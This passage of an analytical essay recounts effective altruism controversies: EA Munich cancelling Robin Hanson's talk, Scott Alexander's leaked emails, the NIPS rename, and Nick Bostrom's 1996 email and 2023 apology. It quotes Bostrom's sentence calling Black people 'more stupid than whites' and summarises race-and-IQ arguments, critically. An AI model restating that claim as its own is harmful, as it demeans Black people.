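The group gave three reasons for cancelling the talk, but said its members disagreed about how strong these were. It often introduced newcomers to effective altruism, and did not want people to associate the movement with Hanson's remarks. The members doubted that they could moderate the event well. They also objected to the remarks themselves. Even if Hanson was only discussing hypotheticals, they wrote, people might take these as recommendations or give them more credence because of his status, and this could revive misogyny. They had a similar concern about his tweet on Juneteenth, the American holiday marking the end of slavery. The main reason they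 saw for going ahead was to avoid encouraging cancel culture.

EA Munich also admitted that it had no clear way of checking whether a speaker suited the group before inviting them, and that it had told Hanson and the audience too little and too late.

The group at first referred only briefly to Hanson's "controversial claims", and he complained on Twitter that it had not adequately explained itself. The organisers then wrote the longer statement, in which they praised his other work and linked to a recording of an earlier talk on tort law so that people could still hear the proposal.

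Later accounts put more weight on outside pressure. One organiser recalled that a possible partner had found the press coverage and said it could not work with the group if Hanson spoke. The organiser also worried that the group would seem unwelcoming to women, since only one of its last 15 speakers had been a woman. Oliver Habryka, who ran LessWrong, met with the organisers after the cancellation. He said nearly all of them were interested in hearing Hanson and mainly feared how others would react, including disruption like the protests the philosopher Peter Singer has faced in Germany over his views on disability. One organisation had explicitly threatened to end its affiliation with the group, but the organisers assured the meeting that this had not played a substantial part in their decision.

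CEA's role was smaller than many critics assumed. The organisers were already considering cancellation when they wrote to CEA, and the employee who replied said either decision could be reasonable. Most of the advice was practical, such as having organisers stay after the questions to talk to anyone who was upset. The employee also pointed out that Hanson's proposal included torture as a possible penalty, which was a concern about the talk itself. After the vote, CEA suggested points for the statement and asked the group to tone down a passage about damage to feminism. The employee later regretted not discussing the wider downsides of withdrawing an invitation.

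### Whether local groups should be free to choose

The longest criticism was Larks's *Avoiding Munich's Mistakes*, posted on the EA Forum in October 2020. Larks accepted that local groups must make the final decision but thought CEA had advised this one badly. Effective altruists value the search for important problems that everyone else has missed, and Larks saw Hanson's posts on sexual inequality as part of that search. Larks argued that penalising him for them would discourage anyone else with a strange idea.

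Larks also thought the criticism of Hanson was irrelevant to a talk on tort law, and that the group was inconsistent because it had hosted a talk on psychedelic drugs a month earlier. Larks found the fear of reviving misogyny bizarre, since the audience would be a couple of dozen people on a video call. Larks compared the group's freedom to choose speakers to that of American employers, who can dismiss workers for almost any reason but not for their race. Larks argued that a local group should have similar freedom, but should not use it to give in to public shaming.

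Under the analogy, eight volunteers would have to meet a demanding standard. The law protects workers from losing their livelihood, whereas Hanson lost an unpaid evening talk and kept his professorship. The charge of inconsistency is also weaker than it looks, because a talk on psychedelics, though controversial, gives no particular group reason to think the organisers hold them in low regard. Larks had a point about the scale of the danger, though one defender of the group replied that the organisers feared the spread of Hanson's ideas in general and merely did not want to contribute to it.

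*Some thoughts on the EA Munich Robin Hanson incident*, which a CEA employee wrote in a personal capacity, agreed with Larks that Slate had been unfair to Hanson and that groups should usually choose speakers for their best ideas. But it argued that a small group has good reason not to host someone if most of its members don't want to. A local group that withdraws an invitation disappoints very few people, while a large university may disappoint thousands. Organisers also bear the consequences of a bad event. After one group in the United States hosted Singer, students knew it for two years only as "the group that invited Peter Singer".

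Several people who replied to Larks doubted that the movement owed Hanson special protection. One wrote that Hanson had called altruism mostly a way of showing off and had never obviously supported the movement, so he deserved only the respect due to any decent academic. Another asked Larks to say which conduct would justify refusing a speaker, arguing that rules agreed in advance would protect unpopular people better than hasty judgements. Others preferred to judge each case separately.

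They also argued about whether the group had given in to bullies. Habryka put the probability at 85 to 90 per cent that the situation was close enough to blackmail that yielding would invite more threats. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that other people's reactions must sometimes count, because the organisers should obviously cancel the event if someone credibly threatened to bomb it.

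Another commenter distinguished threats from warnings. Suppose a student thinks a speaker is a misogynist and tells the organisers that she will protest and criticise them in the student newspaper. If she would do this even with no hope of changing their minds, she is warning them, not blackmailing them. Organisers who treat her as a bully will miss any compromise and may convince her that they are acting in bad faith. By this test, the partner that declined to work with EA Munich was probably giving a warning. People who planned to disrupt the talk would have been a different case, but the organisers only feared that there might be some.

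### Scott Alexander and The New York Times

Alexander's case concerned his beliefs, and the evidence was harder to interpret. He deleted his blog, Slate Star Codex, in June 2020 because Cade Metz, a New York Times reporter, planned to print his full name. He wrote under his first and middle names, Scott Alexander, and feared for his psychiatric practice and his safety. He restored the old posts within weeks, and in January 2021 he started a new blog, Astral Codex Ten, and revealed his own surname, Siskind.

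Metz's article, "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", appeared on 13 February. He presented the blog as a guide to how influential people in technology think, including some who build AI, and described the neoreactionaries and others who commented there. In the passage that caused the most anger, he wrote that Alexander had aligned himself with Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, and had elsewhere noted Murray's belief that Black people are genetically less intelligent than white people.

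Alexander replied the same weekend that the article was misleading. He wrote that he had agreed with Murray about poverty, and that Metz had combined this with a separate remark to suggest that he shared Murray's views on race. The original post supports him on that point. It was about class, and although it discussed heredity, the two men's agreement was not about race. Both doubted that retraining would get many poor people out of poverty, and both favoured a basic income.

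A few days later Topher Brennan, a former acquaintance, published emails that he said Alexander had sent him in February 2014. In them Alexander wrote that "human biodiversity" was probably partly correct, or at least that nobody could show it to be wrong. He called neoreactionary writing mostly garbage, said he read it for its occasional valuable insights while criticising the movement, and told Brennan never to repeat what he had said. Brennan wrote that he had not agreed to secrecy and was publishing the emails because Alexander's defenders were denying something he knew to be true.

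Many rationalists thought that Metz's article had smeared Alexander by association and that Brennan had betrayed a confidence by releasing the emails. Critics thought the emails proved that Metz had been right about Alexander, even if he had chosen a poor example. Some also concluded that Alexander had written even-handedly about neoreaction in public to introduce readers to ideas he privately found plausible.

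The emails are good evidence that in 2014 Alexander gave substantial credence to the racial claim, which the genetics societies' position does not support. They are weaker evidence that he planned to spread it, since he had published a very long attack on neoreaction four months earlier. He also did not write that anyone should have fewer rights. But his request for secrecy made it hard for readers to take his public statements on the subject at face value. Neither he nor Hanson became an outcast. *Why so many racists at Manifest*, written by the organisers of a forecasting conference during a later dispute over speakers, lists both men among the conference's 57 featured guests.

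### Machine learning researchers rename a conference

Mainstream AI researchers had meanwhile argued about the abbreviation NIPS, which the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, one of the field's largest meetings, had used since the 1980s. The word is slang for nipples and resembles an ethnic slur for Japanese people. Attendees had made sexual puns on it for years, and after the 2017 meeting women complained publicly about sexist jokes and harassment at machine learning conferences.

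The conference's board polled people who had attended in the previous five years. Of the 2,270 who answered, 1,881 were men and 294 were women. Women were more likely than men to favour a new name, but there was no majority for one overall. In October 2018 the board announced that it would keep the name because the poll had produced no consensus and no clearly better alternative. It also promised other measures to make the conference more welcoming.

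The decision lasted less than a month. Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher at the California Institute of Technology, started a petition to change the name, and prominent researchers supported her. Some began to write "NeurIPS" on their own. On 16 November the board adopted that abbreviation and kept the full name. Opponents complained that activists had overturned a vote, and some said the puns were harmless or that the board should deal with the people who made them.

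A poll was a poor way to settle this. With more than six men for every woman among the respondents, the men's preferences would decide almost any close question. The poll also left out anyone whom the atmosphere had kept away, just as the Extropians' colour-blind statement gave no information about people who had never joined. However, the board could concede the point easily, because adding three letters to the conference's name didn't require anyone to give up an argument or a line of research. Hanson's and Alexander's critics were asking for more than a change of name.

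### Judging ideas and counting who leaves

Many of Hanson's and Alexander's defenders held that people should judge ideas by the evidence, apart from their social effects, and speakers by the quality of their ideas. Their opponents asked who would leave or never join because of what others discussed. Both sides said they wanted better thinking. The defenders feared that people would hide true but unpopular beliefs, and the opponents feared that a group would lose the people best placed to notice its errors.

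In the argument over Munich, the CEA employee imagined a German survivor of sexual abuse who sees the announcement, looks Hanson up, finds the post on rape and decides to avoid effective altruism altogether. Habryka answered that a survivor could reasonably skip a talk on a painful subject. But he argued that people who leave a whole community because one speaker once wrote something offensive on another topic make it very hard to keep a variety of views there, and that accommodating them would drive others out. A critic replied that survivors of sexual abuse are a large group to give up.

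Under *Some thoughts on the EA Munich Robin Hanson incident*, one commenter proposed a compromise in which introductory meetings and Facebook groups could exclude some divisive arguments, such as denials that systemic racism exists, while the EA Forum could still allow them. He said people had told him privately that such arguments seriously harmed them. He argued that everyone must draw a line somewhere, and gave the hypothetical example of Jewish newcomers who found members arguing for Holocaust denial. His opponent said he was inclined to allow even that if the members were sincere, and to answer false arguments with better ones. He wanted the same standards everywhere, and preferred that people who disliked them stay away.

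Few people would run a welcoming meeting on those terms, and the opponent himself was willing to stop members who were only trying to provoke. Wei Dai, who hosts the index of the Extropians archive, saw a difficulty with the compromise too. He suspected that universities had first made undergraduate classes into "safe spaces", and that the students had then kept the same expectations when they became professors. He thought effective altruism might already be changing in a similar way. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano was less alarmed. He estimated a chance of perhaps 2 to 5 per cent that defending free speech in such discussions would one day lose him a significant opportunity.

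Both sides cited private messages that nobody else could check. Dai reported messages from effective altruists who were afraid to criticise cancel culture in public, and the person who wrote the compromise reported messages from people who felt unsafe. The CEA employee had received both kinds, and most of the senders believed that their opponents dominated the public debate. The employee's anonymous surveys suggested that people who wanted more attention to diversity spoke up less than one would expect from their numbers.

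## Nick Bostrom's 1996 email and his 2023 apology

The disputes about Robin Hanson and Scott Alexander had largely been about what the two men meant or believed. With Nick Bostrom's 1996 email, people argued about his apology, especially whether he had withdrawn the email's claim or only its wording. Hardly anyone defended the wording of the email, which he called disgusting when he published it in January 2023.

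### An argument about offending people

In August 1996, subscribers to the Extropians mailing list were discussing how bluntly to address outsiders. One of them, David Musick, had posted in a public debate on HotWired, the website of Wired magazine. Max More told the list that he appreciated Musick's point but that the wording would put up "mental barriers". The accusation that Extropians were a cult had already resurfaced.

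In *Offending People's Minds*, Musick (1996) explained that he wanted to state ideas with "no sugar coating", not to insult anyone. He argued that listeners who take intellectual offence will try to rebut an idea and so have to think about it, whereas those who take emotional offence shut it out.

Bostrom, then a 23-year-old student at the London School of Economics, answered on 24 August. He wrote that he had always liked an "uncompromisingly objective" way of speaking, and that the more repugnant a statement was, the more it appealed to him, provided it was correct. He gave as an example a sentence calling Black people "more stupid than whites" and added, "I like that sentence and think it is true."

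He then explained what he meant by it. From what he had read, he thought it probable that Black people had a lower average IQ than humanity in general, and he thought IQ correlated highly with what people usually call being smart or stupid. He said he might be wrong about the facts. He did not say what caused the difference, and he denied disliking Black people or thinking it fair to treat them badly. But he expected most people to hear hatred in the sentence, and he illustrated this with a second sentence containing a racial slur.

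Bostrom concluded that many people on the list would appreciate such provocation, but that it might work less well on people outside it. He thought it admirable to get people used to "the offensiveness of truth", but warned that anyone who tried might suffer "some personal damage".

Other subscribers objected. Sarah Marr said that "stupid" is a highly emotive word, so it was naive to expect anyone to take the sentence as objective. She also feared for the reputation of Extropianism as a whole. When Sunah Cherwin suggested choosing words more precisely, Bostrom replied on 26 August that "emotionally contaminated words" were replacing arguments in public debate, and that he would hate to reward this by giving up "the most expressive part of my language".

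On 30 August Bostrom was still defending the sentence. He suggested that his critic had mistaken a remark about a group for a remark about every member of it. Eric Watt Forste replied that this kind of misreading was the problem. He said that people who insist on speaking in ways they know others will misread should expect trouble, and he doubted that the benefits were worth it.

In 2023, Bostrom wrote that he had apologised for the email within 24 hours. He did not quote or link to that apology. His message of 26 August contains no apology, but he sent it nearly 47 hours after the email, so he may well have apologised in between. (The archive's time stamps are unreliable; Marr's reply is stamped 19 hours before the email it quotes.) If Bostrom did apologise, it was probably for the slur or for upsetting people, since he went on defending the sentence for most of a week.

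### How the email resurfaced

Émile Torres found the email in 2022 while working on a series of articles about longtermism and eugenics. In Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, Torres describes wondering at first whether it was authentic and writing to everyone who had taken part in the thread, one of whom confirmed it. Torres also asked Anders Sandberg, Bostrom's long-time collaborator, whom Torres knew from conferences. Sandberg thought the email was probably genuine and then, Torres believes, alerted Bostrom.

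In *The Misfit Prodigy*, a largely admiring chapter about FHI, Ough (2025) gives a matching account from Bostrom's side. Bostrom learned that Torres was likely to publish the email, so he published it himself with an apology dated 9 January. He does not use Twitter, and Sandberg posted the link there that week. Torres's article followed on 23 January, as the first part of *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century*.

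Publishing first let Bostrom show the whole passage and denounce it before anyone else quoted it. But he also reproduced the slur in full, and far more people read the document than would have searched the archive. Torres wrote that the planned article would have used the email only as background, and that the apology had done more to alert the public than anything Torres might have published.

### The fear of smear campaigns

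Bostrom began *Apology for an Old Email* by saying he had heard that somebody was searching the list's archive for embarrassing material. He described the list as unmoderated and full of "silly, mistaken, or outright offensive stuff", some of it his own. He wrote that it would probably have been best for everyone to forget it, but he feared that people would use selected pieces in "smear campaigns", so he had decided to get rid of "the very worst of the worst" himself.

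Torres thought that Bostrom was writing as if he were the victim and that he cared more about public relations than morality. Torres also quoted a line Bostrom had added to his website, in which he complained of distractions "buzzing menacingly around our ears like a swarm of bloodthirsty mosquitos". Torres took the mosquitos to be Bostrom's critics, though Bostrom did not say so.

In the comments on the EA Forum post *I support Bostrom*, one of his defenders drew the opposite conclusion from the same opening, arguing that it was so obviously bad for Bostrom's image that it showed he had standards he would not give up to protect himself. The commenter also asked what other reason there was to apologise, since the email had not yet done any known harm. Someone else replied that the email was about to become public and hurt people, and that a good apology could have reduced the hurt.

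The defender was right that Bostrom was candid about his motive. But Bostrom spent three paragraphs regretting that someone had found the email, and people who wanted to know whether he regretted writing it had to read through them.

### The repudiation

Bostrom then wrote that he completely repudiated the email. He called his use of the slur repulsive, apologised "unreservedly", and said the email did not accurately represent his views, "then or now".

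It is less clear what he was repudiating. The Daily Beast's *Top Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Admits Writing 'Disgusting' N-Word Mass Email* noted that he did not explicitly apologise for the substance of his remarks about IQ. The words "then or now" are also hard to reconcile with the thread, in which he said he thought the sentence was true and defended it six days later. Perhaps he meant that readers would see in it a contempt he had never felt, but if so, he needed to say that.

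In *Linkpost: Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"*, a long discussion on the EA Forum, one critic could not tell why Bostrom had written the email or what had changed his mind. Another thought the email's first line explained why he wrote it: he had enjoyed the tension between a repugnant sentence and what he took to be its literal truth, as philosophers enjoy paradoxes. A third said he had at least been arguing against offending people when he wrote something offensive. That is only half right, because he advised against offensive language only when talking to outsiders and expected many people on the list to like it.

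Bostrom never addressed his enjoyment of the sentence. A commenter on *Brief note on why EA should be careful to remain inclusive* argued that this enjoyment ruled out many of the more charitable readings. Someone can believe an unwelcome claim and regret it, but Bostrom had written that he liked the sentence. The commenter found no explanation in the apology of why such sentences no longer appealed to Bostrom.

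Sandberg said on Twitter that the email did not reflect the man he had known for 25 years, and that it had become "significantly more offensive in the current cultural context". People who had been students in the 1990s replied that it would have been just as shocking then. There is little support for Sandberg's view in the 1996 thread, where subscribers objected to the wording straight away even though the list tolerated a lot of provocation.

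Others thought that almost everyone has done something as bad. One participant in the linkpost discussion tried to prove this with arithmetic. He assumed that in any given hour a person has a 1 in 32,768 chance of doing something at least as horrible, the same as the chance of tossing 15 heads in a row. Over the roughly 279,000 hours that Bostrom had been an adult, the chance of never doing so would be (1 − 1/32,768)^279,000, or about 0.02 per cent. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends entirely on the hourly chance he picked. If it were a hundred times smaller, about 92 per cent of people would never do anything as bad over the same period.

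### Unequal conditions and the charities

Describing his "actual views", Bostrom wrote that unequal access to education, nutrients and basic health care leads to unequal social outcomes, "including sometimes disparities in skills and cognitive capacity". He called this deeply unfair and "a huge moral travesty".

Critics thought Bostrom's apology repeated the original claim in politer language. The pseudonymous forum writer titotal compared it to insulting someone's mother for her weight, apologising for the rude word, and then adding that her body mass index really is well above average. In *Does EA understand how to apologize for things*, titotal argued that the truth of such a statement doesn't matter, because making it again upsets the person who was hurt.

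Bostrom's defenders could reply that he was blaming injustice for the disparities, not mocking people for them. As one of them said, he also could not have avoided the subject, given what he had written in 1996. But his list of causes leaves out racial discrimination, a strange omission from an apology for a racist email.

He then named six organisations to which he had given "many thousands of pounds" over the years: BasicNeeds, the Black Health Alliance, the Christian Blind Mission, GiveDirectly, the Iodine Global Network and the SCI Foundation. The list fits the concern he had just expressed, since most of the six work on poverty or health, and a lack of iodine in early life can impair a child's mental development.

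Torres was unimpressed by Bostrom's donations, and recalled a professor in Sweden who had argued over lunch that white people would only feel enough sympathy to donate if they accepted that Black people were genetically inferior. Torres concluded that donating to poor countries does not show that someone isn't a racist. That is true, but Bostrom's years of giving to such causes are still some evidence that he meant it when he denied wanting Black people treated badly. The donations do not make amends for the email, and Bostrom did not claim that they did.

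### Did he retract the claim?

In the most disputed passage of the apology, Bostrom asked whether genes contribute to differences between groups in cognitive ability. He wrote that the question was outside his expertise and did not particularly interest him, and that he would leave it to people with more relevant knowledge to debate whether genetic or epigenetic factors play any role in addition to environmental ones.

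The person who started the linkpost discussion thought this passage sounded like a dog whistle, a coded signal to racists. Another critic said Bostrom had lost the right to stay out of the question by raising it, and that leaving it open made both sides look legitimate. A third compared the passage to asking whether Black people are worth as much as white people and leaving the answer to experts. That comparison is unfair, as someone replied, because even in 1996 Bostrom had distinguished between people's intelligence and how others should treat them.

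The main defence was that people should be able to say they do not know. One participant argued that a community will run into serious trouble if it makes people assert things they are unsure of. The participant also thought proving groups equal was a weak defence against racism, because no finding about averages could make racism acceptable. John Turner had given geneticists much the same warning in the 1970s.

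Cinera, a Black Nigerian who had moved to Britain the year before and was training for AI safety work, wrote *I support Bostrom*. Cinera was relieved that Bostrom had not compromised his "epistemic integrity" by expressing more acceptable views than he held. Cinera changed the title after a reader complained that it encouraged people to take sides.

Another Black commenter answered that nobody would praise Bostrom's integrity if he had come out as a Holocaust denier. This person considered the racial claim about as discredited as Holocaust denial, and said that most Black people they had talked to about the apology were deeply hurt by it. Cinera replied that the claim might well be false but that the evidence for it was not as weak as the evidence for Holocaust denial, and readily agreed not to speak for all Black effective altruists.

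Cinera's praise makes sense only if Bostrom privately held a view he knew was unpopular. Torres inferred the same thing and condemned him for it, finding it hard to avoid the conclusion that he still believed white people were more intelligent. But someone with no opinion on the genetics would have written the same three sentences, so they don't show what Bostrom believes.

Some defenders tried to show that he had nothing to retract. An anonymous contributor under the *Brief note* post observed that his factual view was close to a 1996 report by an American Psychological Association task force. The task force put the gap between the average IQ scores of Black and white Americans at about 15 points. It did not think obvious bias in the tests or differences in income and status fully explained the gap. It found no direct support for a genetic explanation either, and concluded that nobody knew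 the cause.

The report supports a statement about test scores in the United States, but Bostrom had written about Black people and "mankind in general", and had summed this up by calling Black people stupid. The contributor did not defend that, and thought Bostrom should have apologised more fully and shown that he understood why the email upset people.

Bostrom could have retracted his 1996 claim without taking a position on genetics, which he had not mentioned in the original email. He had said then that a crude sentence was true, but in 2023 he answered a different question and never said directly whether he still thought so. Without pretending to any expertise, he could have written that he had made the claim based on a little reading, that he had no business doing so, and that he withdrew it. *Some brief, off-the-cuff sociological reflections on the Bostrom email*, another forum post,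 took a similar middle position. Its writer was glad that Bostrom had not distorted his beliefs under pressure, but thought he had failed to take responsibility for his email's lack of feeling or to explain how he had come to reject it.

### The answer on eugenics

Bostrom next asked whether he supported eugenics and answered, "No, not as the term is commonly understood." He condemned the atrocities committed in its name. He explained that bioethicists sometimes use the word so broadly that it covers the genetic screening available to parents undergoing IVF. He favoured wide parental choice in such matters, including some uses for enhancement rather than therapy, and cited three of his papers and a book he had edited.

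The apology's discussion of eugenics baffled readers, because the email had nothing to do with the subject. By titotal's count, Bostrom spent five of nine paragraphs on his current views and one on apologising, although he apologised again at the end. titotal asked readers to imagine Bostrom reading the apology aloud to an ordinary Black person and reaching the part about his papers on genetic enhancement. titotal also blamed this part for setting off arguments about race science on the EA Forum and elsewhere.

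Bostrom's defenders answered that he works on bioethics, where "eugenics" has several meanings, and that it was reasonable for him to say which he accepted. Torres suggested a simpler explanation in a footnote: Bostrom brought up eugenics because Torres was preparing articles about it. If so, Bostrom was answering an accusation his readers had not yet seen.

The accusation had some basis in his work. VICE's *Prominent AI Philosopher and 'Father' of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* quoted his 2002 paper on existential risks, in which he listed "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children until the species became "less brainy but more fertile". He added that the trend might not hold, or that genetic engineering might offset it. He did not mention race in that passage, though Torres argued that a racial link was easy to see. This was a real dispute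 about his philosophy, and he would have done better to answer it in a separate document.

### Testing the apology against research

In *An Exploration of the Structure of Effective Apologies*, Lewicki, Polin and Lount (2016) tested six components of an apology, singly and in combination. They asked 333 adults, and then 422 students, to imagine hiring an accountant who had filed an incorrect tax return for a client in a previous job. The adults read descriptions of what an apology contained, and the students read actual apologies. In general, people rated apologies with more components as more effective.

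| Component | What Bostrom wrote | What he left out |
|---|---|---|
| Expression of regret | He apologised "unreservedly" and said he recoiled from the email | Regret for the claim itself |
| Explanation | The thread was about offensive communication, and he was a student | Why he liked the sentence, and what changed |
| Acknowledgement of responsibility | He called the email his own and "idiotic and offensive" | Whom it hurt, and how |
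| Declaration of repentance | He rejected the email "utterly" | A promise about his future conduct |
| Offer of repair | Only a list of past donations | Any new step |
| Request for forgiveness | Nothing | The request |

The missing request for forgiveness matters least. ZME Science quoted Lewicki as saying that such a request is "the one you can leave out if you have to". The Association for Psychological Science's *Effective Apologies Include Six Elements* lists responsibility, explanation and repair as the most important components. Bostrom's acknowledgement of responsibility and his explanation were incomplete, and he did not offer repair.

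However, one reply to titotal pointed out that making amends in public is hard because the public may see the offer as a cynical attempt to look good, whereas an individual can accept or reject it. The same person thought that people on social media demand apologies so quickly that the quality of the apologies suffers.

Lewicki and colleagues also varied the reason for the incorrect tax return, telling some participants that the applicant had not known the rules and others that he had made the errors on purpose. Participants were less willing to accept an apology for dishonesty than for incompetence. This may help explain why readers of the same text by Bostrom disagreed so strongly, since many of his critics saw a moral failing where many of his defenders saw a young man's clumsy wording.

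In *Does Apologizing Work?*, published in Behavioural Public Policy, the political scientist Richard Hanania examined whether public figures should apologise. He gave members of the public accounts of two real controversies, Senator Rand Paul's comments on civil rights law and the economist Larry Summers's remarks on women in science. About half the participants read that the man had apologised, and the rest that he had stood firm. Paul's apology made no difference to whether people would vote for him. In the Summers case, women and liberals who read about an apology were more likely to say he should have faced negative consequences. The effects on other groups were smaller or absent.

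Hanania had a personal stake in the question, since HuffPost reported in 2023 that he had once written racist articles under a pseudonym. That doesn't invalidate a randomised experiment, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who had no such history, reported in 2019 that apologies for offensive behaviour tended to reduce support in his surveys too. One explanation is that undecided people take an apology as evidence that the speaker did something wrong. But Hanania compared apologising with standing firm, so his results provide little evidence about whether a fuller apology would have helped Bostrom more than the one he wrote.

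The form of an apology may matter as well. Bostrom posted his as a PDF, so readers could not see any physical signs of remorse. In *Embodied Remorse* (2020), the psychologist Matthew Hornsey and colleagues found that such signs made people respond better to public apologies but hardly affected forgiveness.

All these experiments are a weak guide to how a community will react. Most participants judged a stranger in a story, and De Cremer, Pillutla and Folmer found in 2011 that people value an apology less when they receive it than they expect to when they imagine it. But effective altruists had read Bostrom's books, worked with him or built careers on his ideas, and they could see what their colleagues thought before deciding.

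EA Forum users' votes were split. On the forum's *Bostrom apology* page, the leading critical post has 231 points, Cinera's defence 156 and titotal's critique 151. In the linkpost discussion, two comments calling the apology reasonable were among the most popular. One participant thought votes were a better guide to opinion than comments, because defending Bostrom in public was riskier than criticising him.

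The people the email insulted also had more at stake than any participant in an experiment. Deborah Ogunnoiki, a Black student at Oxford who was taking philosophy, told the student newspaper Cherwell that it terrified her that someone who "could've taught me or taught the people who taught me" would suggest her race made her less intelligent. *Philosophy don apologises for racist email* quoted her after Bostrom had published his apology, which had not reassured her.

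## Responses to the Bostrom email, and the closing of his institute

Bostrom dated his apology 9 January 2023. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) condemned his words on 12 January, and Oxford's philosophy faculty did so on 13 January. Oxford closed his Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in April 2024, and some reports of the closure mentioned the email. But the faculty had stopped FHI from hiring about two years before the email surfaced.

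### CEA's one-paragraph statement

In a one-paragraph statement on 12 January, CEA said that "all people count equally" is a core belief of effective altruism. It condemned Bostrom's "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words" and rejected his racist language and the "callous discussion of ideas" that had harmed Black people. CEA did not link to the email or the apology, or mention that the email was 26 years old.

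Shakeel Hashim, who managed CEA's communications, posted the paragraph on the EA Forum as *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom's email* (2023). Oliver Habryka of LessWrong replied the next morning that few things CEA had produced had made him feel so badly represented. He doubted that it reflected the views of CEA's own staff, let alone those of the effective altruism movement. He thought that organisations do not have beliefs and that pretending they do is mostly a way to avoid responsibility, so anyone at CEA with something to say should say it as an individual.

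Habryka also could not tell whether CEA was condemning the email or the apology, which he and many other effective altruists found reasonable. He suspected CEA was being deliberately vague, because condemning the apology would anger members and accepting it would anger outsiders.

Other readers thought it unfair to leave out the email's date and Bostrom's claim to have apologised in 1996. One disliked the "PR speak" and wanted a message that sounded as if a person had written it, even if it drew more criticism. Another accused CEA of "publicly knifing a long-term colleague" when it could have said nothing.

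Hashim replied on 20 January that CEA had drafted the paragraph as a quotation for journalists, and that posting it on the forum was the wrong way to speak to the community. He said that the paragraph referred to the email and that the ambiguity had not occurred to him, and he apologised for not linking to the email. He was still glad that CEA had said something, and reported that many members were too.

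CEA had condemned the email but taken no position on the apology, which was what members were arguing about. The acting director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, writing on Twitter in the first person, called the apology a missed opportunity for a "clear and unequivocal disavowal of 'race science'".

The best argument for CEA's statement came from a reader who gave money to GiveDirectly but did not belong to the effective altruism movement. The donor found Bostrom's explanation off-putting, and would have concluded that the movement tolerated racism, or cared more about avoiding controversy than about welcoming people of colour, if no institution had responded. When someone asked how a movement that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly in Africa, could have a racism problem, the donor replied that a person can think Black people are less intelligent and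 still send aid to Africa.

A short statement suits readers like this donor, who want to know where an organisation stands and will not read a long discussion. CEA could have met most of the objections by adding a date, a link and a sentence about the apology, which would not have made the statement much longer.

### What "all people count equally" means

Habryka also disputed CEA's first sentence. He wrote that in almost ten years he had never heard anyone in effective altruism seriously argue that all people count equally. He pointed to the quality-adjusted life year, a measure that combines how long people live with how healthy they are and usually favours saving the young over the old. He said he valued people about equally because populations do not seem to differ much in their basic cognitive makeup, and that he had no deeper commitment to doing so. If populations did differ a lot,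 he wrote, effective altruists would face "a real moral dilemma". He expected any variation to be small and not to match racist stereotypes.

Amber Dawn's reply scored slightly higher than his objection, 187 points to 177. Dawn took CEA to mean that one person's wellbeing is no more important than another's. QALYs are compatible with this, because a young person who dies loses more good years than an old person. CEA had linked to an essay that explained the principle in these terms, and Hashim confirmed that this was the intended meaning.

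Dawn's reading is the more natural one. Habryka's reading makes equal treatment depend on what researchers learn about people's minds. Bostrom's email also gave no reason to raise the question. It was about IQ, and on the usual utilitarian view a person's happiness or suffering counts the same whatever their test score. Habryka was making a philosophical point and thought people should count about equally in practice. But his comment was near the top of the page, and it could easily have added to the concerns of a visitor who came to the forum worried about racism.

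### One thread for the whole subject

The EA Forum soon had so many posts about Bostrom that its moderators tried a new approach, opening one thread for the subject and labelling all other posts about it "Personal Blog". Posts with this label appear on the front page only for users who opt in, though anyone can find them in the lists of recent discussions and all posts. Under CEA's statement, a moderator pinned a note reminding people that many readers found the material painful and that keeping to the forum's norms would be harder than usual.

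The moderators also reported that people had been creating accounts over the previous week to vote and comment. They warned that supporters of "human biodiversity" sometimes organise to vote on sites where the subject comes up, so the votes might not represent the forum's usual users. They gave no figures. The vote scores on posts for and against Bostrom are therefore weaker evidence of effective altruists' views than they appear.

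This approach kept the argument away from people who did not want to see it, without banning any opinion. One participant thought a ban would cause more trouble than letting people speak and move on, but said moderators could fairly send people elsewhere if they were still debating race and IQ two weeks later.

The arguments under CEA's statement show the harm of allowing the debate. Within a day, someone claimed without evidence that a large share of committed effective altruists believed in human biodiversity. Another user posted a long list of reasons to reject it. Three days after CEA condemned the "callous discussion of ideas", a third user, who was not from the West, replied that arguments like these had pushed them towards accepting human biodiversity, because the arguments seemed inconsistent.

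### Feeling unwelcome and fearing for open inquiry

In *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"*, a member who had almost never posted on the forum described debating race and IQ as "exceptionally emotionally tough" and told readers not to expect much debate in the comments. A commenter on CEA's statement wrote that it hurts Black effective altruists when influential philosophers use slurs and say they are unsure about race and IQ.

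As with the NIPS poll, the people most affected were the most likely to be missing from the discussion, so it was a poor measure of how many members minded.

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller wrote that he had Asperger's and that effective altruism had been an "oasis" for people like him, who are good at "decoupling", or considering a claim apart from its social context. He argued that such people sometimes say things others find unforgivable, and that punishing them for it would drive out the kind of people who had created the movement. He said he had seen this happen dozens of times in universities. He also thought that Western taboos might exclude people from other cultures, and recalled that students he had taught at a Chinese university wanted to discuss race and intelligence more than he did.

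Several people accepted part of this. One agreed that effective altruists should forgive those who break a social norm by accident, but argued that Bostrom knew which taboo he was breaking, because he had predicted in the email itself how most people would hear his sentence. Another participant, an autistic white man, said that uncensored discussion of race and IQ made him feel sick rather than welcome, and worried that he was associating with bad people. He added that effective altruism exists to do good, not to be a social club for autistic people.

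These replies weaken Miller's claim to speak for neurodivergent members, but his worry had some basis. One person had begun to feel that others were grateful to the "autistic/decoupler/rationalist cluster" for noticing neglected problems but now wanted it to go away. Another concluded that the two kinds of people could no longer share a website and that the community should split.

### The call for Bostrom to step down

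In March 2023 an anonymous writer on the forum urged Bostrom to step down as FHI's director, but to stay at the institute as a senior research fellow and keep his Oxford professorship. Much of the argument concerned his running of FHI, not the email. The writer claimed that Bostrom's micromanagement had led between five and ten administrators to leave in a decade, and that he had neglected relations with the university until the philosophy faculty stopped FHI from hiring. The writer said this freeze had helped to end a programme for young researchers and to drive away most of the staff who worked on AI governance.

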